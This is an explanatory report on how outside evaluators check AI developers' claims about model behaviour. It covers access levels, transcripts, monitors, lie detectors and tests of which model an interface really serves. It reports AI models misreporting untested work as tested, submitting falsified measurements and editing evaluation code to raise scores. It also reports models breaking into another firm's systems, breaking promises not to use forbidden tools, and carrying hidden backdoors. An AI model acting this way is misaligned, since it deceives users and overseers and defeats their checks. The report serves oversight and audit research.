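# Which records of AI model behaviour independent evaluators can verify

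## Kinds of record and what it takes to verify one

AI developers make many public statements about how their models behave, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request, invents a fact or misleads the person using it. Each statement rests on records, which are stored evidence of what the model did, wrote or computed. In most cases the developer both produces and keeps these records. In independent verification, someone outside the company tries to find out whether the records are sound and whether they support the statement. This practice is new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, found that most evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user and that public reporting on their work was sparse.

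In a hypothetical example, a developer reports that its new model deceived users in 3 of 500 test runs while working as a coding assistant. In those three runs, it told the user that it had tested the finished program when it had not.

Several kinds of record could support that figure. The developer's staff calculate the summary score, 3 in 500, from 500 separate verdicts. Each verdict judges one of the model's answers, and each answer is part of a transcript, the stored sequence of inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results from one run. The testing software writes the transcripts and the developer stores them. Many models also write a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Developers often show outsiders a summary of it and keep the raw version private. If someone asked the model afterwards whether it really tested the program, its reply is a self-report,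 which anyone able to query the model can collect. The last kind of record is activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. These are usually lost after a run unless the developer saves them.

### How a run produces these records

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that define its calculation. The model passes the text so far through a stack of layers and produces a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw can stray from the most likely token. Because the draw is usually random, asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

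Activations are the intermediate results of the model's calculation. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, these numbers depend only on the weights and the text, so anyone with the weights and the exact tokens of a run can recompute them later. The printed answer alone is not enough. Researchers read activations with probes, which are small classifiers that learn to detect a property such as lying. The chain of thought is ordinary output, generated token by token like the answer, and is not guaranteed to describe the calculation accurately.

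In an agent run, the model also acts through a program called the scaffold. The scaffold finds commands such as "open this file" in the model's output, runs them and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. When the run ends, a grader (a fixed rule, another model or a person) gives a verdict on it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run stops. A booking agent can finish with "Your flight has been booked" while the database contains no reservation. Similarly, in each of the three deceptions in the example, the final message describes testing but the list of tool calls contains no test, so a grader that read only the final messages would have missed all three.

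Even a full transcript is not enough without a record of how the run was set up and graded. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the log of a run into inputs, execution and outputs, and want the grader's instructions and decision stored too. They warn that the inputs can be hard to reconstruct, because the test's designer, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) adds that a reader of logs has to know the temperature, the token limit and the available tools. In the coding example, a run that hit its token limit just before the test command would look much like one in which the model was never going to run the tests.

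Kirgis and colleagues also collected cases in which the score alone was misleading. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for agents, caused a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. In other cases, agents raised their own scores by editing the evaluation code.

### Four questions for any record

An evaluator can put the same four questions to every record on the list:

1. Is it authentic?
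2. Is it complete?
3. Can someone repeat it?
4. Does it support the conclusion that the developer draws from it?

A record is authentic if the named model produced it and nobody has altered it since. Verifying this takes more than the model's name. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which lists the minimum evidence needed to decide whether common assurances are true, calls for each run record to identify the model, the versions of its tools and the controls around it, such as approval steps, and for all of these to match the ones in use. Published figures can also change, so anyone checking one has to know which edition of the report it came from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on September 3, includes a revision log. On September 22, OpenAI replaced the model's scores on a health benchmark because the earlier tests had used a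 faulty configuration.

Completeness means that the records include all the relevant runs, or a known sample of them. Suppose the developer ran its model on the 500 tasks four times, counted 3, 9, 11 and 8 deceptions, and published only the first batch. Every transcript in that batch is genuine, but none shows that the other three batches exist. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore requires a comparison with a second record that the agent does not write. A cloud provider's bill for four times the expected computing would be one clue that runs are missing. Evaluators cannot check completeness for events that no second record covers.

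A test is repeatable if running it again gives the same result within a stated error. For rare behaviour, that error is wide. If the true rate of deception were exactly 0.6%, another 500 runs would contain no deceptions about one time in twenty, and six or more about one time in twelve. A count of zero in the second test would therefore not discredit the first result. Confidence intervals put limits on this spread.

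Suppose the example passes all three tests. The evaluator has confirmed the model's identity, accounted for every run and repeated the exercise, finding 4 deceptions in 500 tasks. This is still weak evidence for the developer's conclusion that its model rarely deceives users, because the tasks were short and the tools worked every time, so the model had little occasion to pretend. The count is right for those tasks, but it is almost no evidence of how the model behaves when a customer gives it a broken tool or an impossible job.

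A model's reported deception rate can vary widely with the choice of task. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives four rates for gpt-5-thinking: 17% on coding tasks, 11% with broken browsing tools, 9% on questions about images that the testers had removed, and about 2.1% in conversations representative of ordinary use. A developer could truthfully quote any of the four. The choice of task can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. For the coding-deception test in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI deliberately selected tasks likely to draw out dishonesty, and it does not expect the rates to match those in production.

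The grader is another weak point. The 2.1% figure comes from flags that a monitor raised after reading the model's chain of thought. On an internal test set, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The rarer the behaviour, the more such errors distort the measured rate. A grader that wrongly flags one honest run in 200 would report two or three deceptions in 500 runs of an honest model, nearly as many as the developer claims.

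A count of misaligned behaviour also depends on the severity at which counting starts. To forecast how GPT-6 Astra would behave inside the company, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks, kept each conversation up to its last turn, and had Astra write the ending with simulated tools. A monitor rated the endings for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 tasks, or 0.063%, at severity 3 or above, the level at which a reasonable user would strongly object. It flagged 13.62% at severity 1 or 2, more than 200 times as many. OpenAI gives overclaimed success as an example of a low-severity fault, so a count that started at severity 3 might well leave out the false reports of testing in the invented claim.

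A low score can be genuine and still not show that a model behaved badly. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to requests to translate such text, which did not violate its policies.

How much each question matters depends on the form of the claim. Kirgis and colleagues note that a search for dangerous actions may need only a small number of confirmed incidents. One authentic transcript is enough to show that a model sometimes deceives users. A claim that something happened in "only 3 in 500" runs is mostly about the other 497, so completeness matters most. The conclusion also has to stay narrow. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which describes how licensed verification bodies might work, would limit each finding to the uses and conditions in the verification record rather than extending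 it to a developer or a model family in general.

### What kinds of access there are

Most accounts of access use a scheme that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted from software testing. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as token probabilities; Brundage and colleagues also include the chain of thought. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the whole model, including weights and activations, and train it further. Casper and colleagues added outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. This includes documents, source code, training data, internal test results and conversations with staff.

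Black-, grey- and white-box access are successive levels, each including the one before. Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels, and Brundage and colleagues list logs under it. So in the example, an evaluator with the complete weights could generate any number of new runs and still know nothing about the original 500.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper and colleagues agree that black-box access is useful but think it is far from sufficient, because there are too many possible inputs to test and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Opinion has moved toward their view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)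 describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access permits more scrutiny. It also describes a gap between the secure arrangements that are possible and those that developers have put in place.

For a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not release, the records and the access line up roughly as follows.

| Record | Who holds it | Access needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary score | Developer, which publishes it | Outside-the-box: individual runs, grading rules and verdicts |
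| Answers | Developer for its own tests; users for their own conversations | Outside-the-box for the originals; black-box to collect new ones |
| Transcripts | Developer | Outside-the-box for the originals; black-box, with the same tasks and scaffold, to rerun them |
| Chain of thought | Developer, in raw form | Outside-the-box for stored text; grey-box for new runs |
| Self-reports | Whoever asked the model | Black-box to collect them; transcripts or activations to compare them with |
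| Activations | Developer, if it saved them | White-box, or grey-box for selected readings |

### Confirming a claim and testing afresh

Outside evaluators do two jobs, verification and evaluation, which press reports often treat as one. Brundage and colleagues reserve "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system's properties. To verify the 3-in-500 claim, an evaluator would obtain the 500 transcripts, grade them again, rerun the tasks and check the reasoning from the count to the conclusion. For a fresh evaluation, they would write new tasks and count the deceptions in those.

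The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly divides confirmation into three activities. Replication reruns the developer's tests, a methodology review checks whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure, and a holistic review examines the argument from the results to the safety conclusion. Each activity can miss some problems. For example, replication alone does not show whether the tasks were well chosen, and a methodology review cannot catch errors that arise only when the tests run.

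A fresh test doesn't depend on the developer's choices, but it also can't verify the developer's number. If new tasks produced 40 deceptions in 500 runs, the original count of 3 could still be correct, but the broader conclusion that the model rarely deceives would be weaker. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports tests that Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator, ran before the model's release. GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, though it deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. The lower rate agrees with the direction of OpenAI's own comparison, but Apollo's tests could not have confirmed the 2.1% figure, which came from different conversations and a different grader.

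### Who the evaluators are

Governments run some of the best-placed evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have tested models before release. The UK institute wrote a new test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside software projects during a simulated security exercise.

Non-profits have recently had the most access inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one employee of the non-profit METR spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating an incident in which the company's models had broken into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. Even on site, the investigators could not query the model involved.

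Academic researchers mostly test public products from outside, and commercial firms such as Gray Swan and Irregular supply specialised testing, much of it on security. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns black-box access to external researchers, grey-box to trusted third parties, and grey- or white-box to regulators. The leading developers appear to give less access than this. Brundage and colleagues, surveying practice up to December 2025, found that outside evaluators rarely if ever saw model internals or chains of thought. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that most outside testing still went through an API, the interface that lets software send queries to a model.

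Funding and access complicate the independence of all these groups. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes funding. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without an agreement risk losing access or facing legal threats.

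## Choosing the access that a claim requires

To work out what access to request, an evaluator can write the claim as a statement that could turn out to be false, identify which record would look different if it were false, and then determine what access they need to see that record. An evaluator who starts from the access on offer can easily end up checking a similar claim that is easier to test.

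The developer of the coding assistant might make several claims that require different kinds of access. "The model deceived users in 3 of our 500 runs" is about particular past runs, so checking it requires the stored transcripts. "The model refuses as often in Hindi as in English" is about outputs, so an outsider can test it with an ordinary account and enough money for queries. "The model cannot write working malware" is harder to check because refusals in the public product hide what the model can do. The evaluator needs a version without refusal training, or permission to train the model further. "When the model reports a test that it never ran, it has made an honest mistake" is partly about the model's internal state at the time. Transcripts help to check this claim, and activations might help more.

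Deeper access can also reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. Suppose a claim depends on how often a model picks answer B to a multiple-choice question, and the true rate is 2%. After 500 queries, an evaluator who sees only the answers can estimate the rate with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, while one who sees the token probabilities can read the rate from a single query. This works only when the behaviour consists of one or two tokens. An agent's failure to run a test spans thousands of tokens, so the evaluator still has to count how often it happens across runs.

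### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed a scale for requests like these in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They designed it for tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, but most of it applies to other claims too. They separately consider access to the model, information about it and time to work, then combine them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before.

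| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries before release, chain of thought, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, safety filters on or off | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, brief assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
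| AL2 | Grey-box: adds further training on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, token probabilities, filter responses | Adds tool and sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients, further training towards any goal, full access to the filters | Adds full internal reports and transcripts, contents of the training data, scaffold design, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

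Checkpoints are copies of the model saved during training. Gradients measure how a small change to the input or weights would change the output.

The last column refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what that means in practice. It recognises three standards. Best practice is what model providers already accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks, the state of the art goes beyond that, and more innovative methods go further still. Charnock and colleagues matched these standards to the access levels based on their own reading of the code. They concede that other readings are possible and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

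The 20 days come from the code itself, but evaluators have often had much less time. Outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators have also had little information. When METR wanted to know how its findings compared with OpenAI's internal results, the company assured it that the two did not conflict, but readers cannot check this. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless judged AL2 clearly feasible for leading developers. On AL3, they wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

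An evaluator is still better off asking for particular items than for a level. The transcripts behind the 3-in-500 claim are available only at AL3, which also includes activations and gradients that the check does not need. Charnock and colleagues allow for this, since a company can combine shallow access to the model with detailed information about it. The levels are also defined differently in different documents. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British security think tank RUSI, borrows the same three levels but puts the raw chain of thought in AL2 instead of AL1. If an evaluator reports only that it had "AL1 access", readers therefore cannot know whether it saw the model's reasoning.

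### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, where an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every input, and a model may have backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. An evaluator could send a million ordinary requests and never hit the trigger. With white-box access, the evaluator can use gradients to search for inputs that cause problems, or briefly train the model to bring out an ability that it normally suppresses.

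Later experiments gave mixed evidence on how much access beyond an API helps evaluators. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites two of them. In an auditing game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, and a team with only API access did not. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2026) found that white-box lie detectors beat black-box ones only weakly.

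Goyal and colleagues then tested how much each extra piece of access adds and whether anything else can replace it. To simulate an auditor, they trained a small neural network to audit models for which they already knew the right answer. They varied the number of queries the auditor could make, the size of its network (a stand-in for computing power), and how far into the model it could see, starting at the output and moving back through the hidden layers between output and input. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

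The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, pushing some towards large gaps and others towards small ones, and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the auditor's network was reasonably large. A larger network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and seeing more of the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is to be expected because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so the auditor mostly needs more outputs.

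The other two audits sort good replies from bad ones, and the measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad replies that a detector catches against the share of good ones that it wrongly flags, as its threshold for flagging changes. If the detector gives every reply a suspicion score, AUROC is also the probability that a random bad reply scores higher than a random good one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

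#### Detecting a substituted response

In the second audit, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues substituted the most similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. An auditor given only the final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries it made and however large its network, because a yes or no contains no trace of the input that produced it.

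Averaged over the other settings, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers lose. The total was still only about 0.69, although this average includes auditors with a single query per model. Increasing the number of queries helped up to about 100.

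The classifiers were tiny, with five input features, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a commercial chatbot. The activations also came straight from the substituted input. A developer could instead try to fabricate activations that fit the original query. That would take more work than changing a yes to a no, but the experiment did not test whether the auditor would notice.

#### Detecting lies

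The third audit used four language models whose weights anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection of labelled lies and honest replies. In the transcripts that Goyal and colleagues used for training, a user asks whether a statement is true, and separate instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the instructions call for deception and the model wrongly answers a question that it otherwise gets right. The auditor saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

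Average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that same layer. Nearly all the benefit of access to hidden layers came from this one, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Results differed considerably between models, however, so a rule about access that suits one model may be wrong for another. The auditor scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma from the text of the reply alone, and on Mistral more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

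The auditor scored much lower on kinds of lies it had not trained on. With the most data and full access, its average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. It did no better than guessing, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, in a new setting where a model under pressure gives a different answer than it does in neutral conditions. Extra training transcripts tended to make unfamiliar lies harder to detect, and in this setting extra layers did too. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the auditor had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie.

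Nobody instructed the coding assistant to lie about its tests, so the AUROC of 0.67 is probably a better guide for that claim than 0.98. If the suspicion scores of lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 could catch 90% of the lies while wrongly flagging about 5% of honest replies, or 26 of the 497 honest runs. At 0.67, catching 90% of the lies would mean wrongly flagging about 370 honest runs.

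Casper and colleagues therefore look right about some claims and not others. An evaluator can estimate a fairness gap well from outputs but cannot detect a substituted yes-or-no answer from them at all. For familiar lies, slightly more than black-box access gave most of the benefit. These experiments don't show that the deepest access is useless, because they stop at activations. They leave out gradients, changes to the weights, and training data, which an evaluator would want when looking for a backdoor.

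Goyal and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who cannot get one resource could ask for more of another. Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access can partly offset a short deadline, but they think different aspects of access mostly cannot replace each other. A hidden backdoor, for example, is very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different faults. Before accepting a larger query budget in exchange for access, an evaluator should ask whether more outputs of the same sort could ever reveal the fault in question.

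### Why developers refuse, and what they could safely give

Developers worry about theft even when an evaluator has only an API. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and structure, and a competitor can use distillation to train a cheaper copy on many of a model's answers. Trade secrets are also a concern because, as Charnock and colleagues note, an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Access can also expose personal information, and outsiders have extracted pieces of training data through ordinary queries.

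Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, tried to sort these fears by the type of access that causes them. They consulted 39 experts, mostly through three workshops in late 2025 that included developers, evaluators and security specialists. Their matrix rates most combinations of access type and risk type as low, medium or high. A high rating means that the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it.

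Permission to change a model's internals rated worst overall, with high risks of tampering, getting past safety measures, turning the model to harmful use, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Permission to read the internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. The developer's own test data and results rate high only for accidental exposure, and Hurel and colleagues put them among the least risky types of access overall. That helps anyone checking the 3-in-500 claim, because the record that matters most is one of the safer ones to share. Some transcripts would still need redaction, and Charnock and colleagues mention details about pathogens and weaknesses in safeguards as examples of what to remove.

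The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Hurel and colleagues illustrate the risks with real incidents, but most of these did not involve evaluators. The closest case is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta had sent the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak shows the risk of handing out copies of a model, but an evaluator can examine activations without holding a copy.

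The matrix also puts all access to model internals in one row, from a single activation to the complete weights. The lie detector that Goyal and colleagues trained needed only a summary of 256 numbers per reply for each layer it used. A developer could calculate such a summary on its own servers and release nothing else. This would protect the weights, but the evaluator would have to trust that the numbers came from the right model.

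Charnock et al. and Hurel et al. propose similar safeguards, many of them already common in other industries. The model can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works through a special interface. Evaluators can read sensitive documents in a secure room on site, with an escort. The developer can limit their accounts to the files that the task requires, set the accounts to expire on a certain date, and require evaluators by contract to destroy their data afterwards. Company staff have to set up and supervise these arrangements. Charnock et al. count that staff time as a real constraint, and suggest that a standard protocol and a single contact person would reduce it.

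### Protecting the evaluator's tests

Most of those measures protect the developer from the evaluator, but the evaluator also needs to protect the test. Every question sent through an API reaches the developer's servers. If the developer keeps the questions, a later model may be trained on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test will then partly measure memory. A developer could also recognise the evaluator's account and treat its queries differently. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued for protecting both sides in a 2025 position paper, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*.

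Some proposed safeguards make this problem worse. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review the pattern of their queries. A log detailed enough to detect theft also reveals the evaluator's questions and methods to the developer.

A secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, could protect both the developer and the evaluator. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the test, and only the results they have agreed on come out. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data, could provide some of the same protection. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought that such tools still had to become more efficient on large computations and easier to run. Enclaves, for example, required all the parties to be online at once. If the agreed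 result is only a score, the evaluator also never sees the transcripts, and so cannot find a faulty grader or a run that ended early.

An easier precaution is to send only part of the test now and keep a matched part for a later model. If that model does much better on the questions already sent than on the ones held back, its training probably included the questions already sent.

### Working inside the company or outside it

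Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation.

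The main advantage of embedding evaluators is that they can check things that querying a model cannot reveal. Anthropic expects these evaluators to observe models during training, follow the decisions made about them and talk to staff. In the coding example, they could ask the engineer who ran the 500 tasks whether there were other batches, then search the company's computing records for them.

Working on site does not guarantee such access. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were still unsettled and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

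Critics have focused on Accenture's independence, since Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding but says neither exists yet. The article also points out that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has a business relationship to protect beyond the evaluation contract. Anthropic considers Accenture's knowledge of how large organisations use AI an advantage. That knowledge may well improve the tests, but it doesn't address the concern about Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic.

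That same week, outside experts set out their own terms for embedding evaluators at both companies in a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the companies, in negotiations that also covered publication rights, worried that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time.

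Both measures would protect secrets but could weaken the evaluation. An engineer may say less about missing test runs when a colleague is listening, and the observer would learn the evaluator's methods. A ban on working at two companies at once would make it harder to compare them, and experienced evaluators are probably scarce already. Reuters also reported the more basic problem that judging a risk can require information a company regards as secret. Experts were concerned, too, that the companies choose their own reviewers.

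Evaluators outside the companies depend on them less, but they still face suspicion. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some third-party evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The practical advantage of outside evaluation is that many groups can test the same public product and check each other's work, so the findings do not depend on any single contract. However, the product limits how evaluators can query it, and its safety filters obscure what the underlying model can do.

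How much an evaluator loses by staying outside depends on the claim. In the lie-detection experiment, detection using 3,000 transcripts without model internals worked almost as well as detection using 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.90 against 0.92). With such similar results, a reader might reasonably prefer the outside evaluator, who has fewer obligations to the developer. Checking the original 500 transcripts requires inside access, because the developer holds the only copies. Outsiders can still help by reporting suspicious behaviour for an embedded evaluator to look up in the company's records, if the embedded evaluator's contract allows the two to talk.

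## Confirming which model answered and repeating the result

Evaluators inside and outside a company need to know which model produced the answers they are judging. The name on an interface is weak evidence because it stands for a combination of weights, system prompt, safety filters and serving software. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers change weights, safety policies and infrastructure without changing the address customers use.

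Some changes are accidents that the provider doesn't notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. Nobody detected them for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. That year, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt on three occasions, because of rogue employees or a bad update.

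The problem is worse for evaluators who go through a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer does not offer it. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (each one model offered at one address) from three of the services. Eleven failed a check of the model's identity, and three more differed substantially from the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on a medical benchmark through the official interface and about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores ranged from slightly below the official figure to nearly twice it. A safety researcher who relied on one of these services could have wrongly reported a danger in the real model or missed one.

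### Comparing answers with a reference

Asking a model what it is does not confirm which model answered. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave only a family name and a developer, and got details such as their own size right less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling the model that it was Llama usually changed even the family name it gave.

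In model equality testing, the evaluator sends the same prompts to the interface under test and to a reference copy, such as downloaded weights running on their own machine, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. They add the average similarity within one set of answers to the average similarity within the other, then subtract twice the average similarity between the sets. If the same model produced both sets, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To check whether a result is far enough from zero to show a real difference, the evaluator can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate each time. If the difference is real, the original result should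 be larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, this test had a median power of 77.4%, where power is the chance of detecting a real difference. The differences included watermarks and quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save money. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and 11 did not match the weights Meta had released. The test caught every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps within the Llama family.

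The test also fails when a provider substitutes only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that sent a fifth of its requests to a quantised model, and the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, and rarely publish them, which also makes it harder to detect a substituted model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that tries to distinguish these differences from substitution. The evaluator needs the weights of the model the provider claims to run. They feed each returned answer through that model and add up the surprise of its tokens, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each one. They then subtract the surprise expected for the model's own writing and divide by the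 standard deviation. A typical answer scores near 0 and a very odd one above 3. Honest settings shift a whole batch of scores together, so the evaluator first finds the temperature at which the batch centres on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

With 200 requests per audit, costing under $0.16 in API charges, the method wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that substituted one answer in ten. A version of the test by Gao and colleagues, recalibrated to tolerate the same variation among honest endpoints, caught none of the 10% substitutions in the settings where *API-TAIL* compared the two. But the new method missed the substitution every time, even with 400 requests, when the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, supplied a tenth of the answers in place of Qwen3.8-27B and those answers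 came from the developer's own platform with ordinary settings. Confusing two neighbouring releases is one of the likelier mistakes in a real evaluation.

Independent evaluators don't have a closed model's weights, so they have to compare one interface with another. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask each interface for random digits or coin flips. Models produce biased answers, and the biases differ enough between models to serve as a fingerprint. When a substitute answered 30% of requests, this method detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. That average excludes pairs of models whose "random" strings were too alike to separate. The method also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered nominally the same model, because of real differences in quantisation and computing routines. A flag shows only that two services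 differ, so the evaluator still has to find out how.

These comparisons depend on a reference that the evaluator trusts. For a closed model, that reference has to be the developer's own interface, so a match shows only that a reseller passes on what the developer serves, not that the developer serves the model described in its safety report. Harmless prompts such as coin flips also leave safety filters untested, because most filters act only on particular kinds of request. And a dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test reliably catches a determined provider, and pointed to hardware that can prove which model ran.

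### Changes over time, and between testing and release

An evaluator can check an interface for changes without an outside reference by comparing its current output with its earlier output. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests and looked for sudden jumps. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. On the live endpoints, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with open weights, where users might expect more stability. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked.

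They also asked some providers what had happened. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The data alone cannot show whether a provider changed the model or the hardware. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on the gateway OpenRouter returned the probabilities that the method needs.

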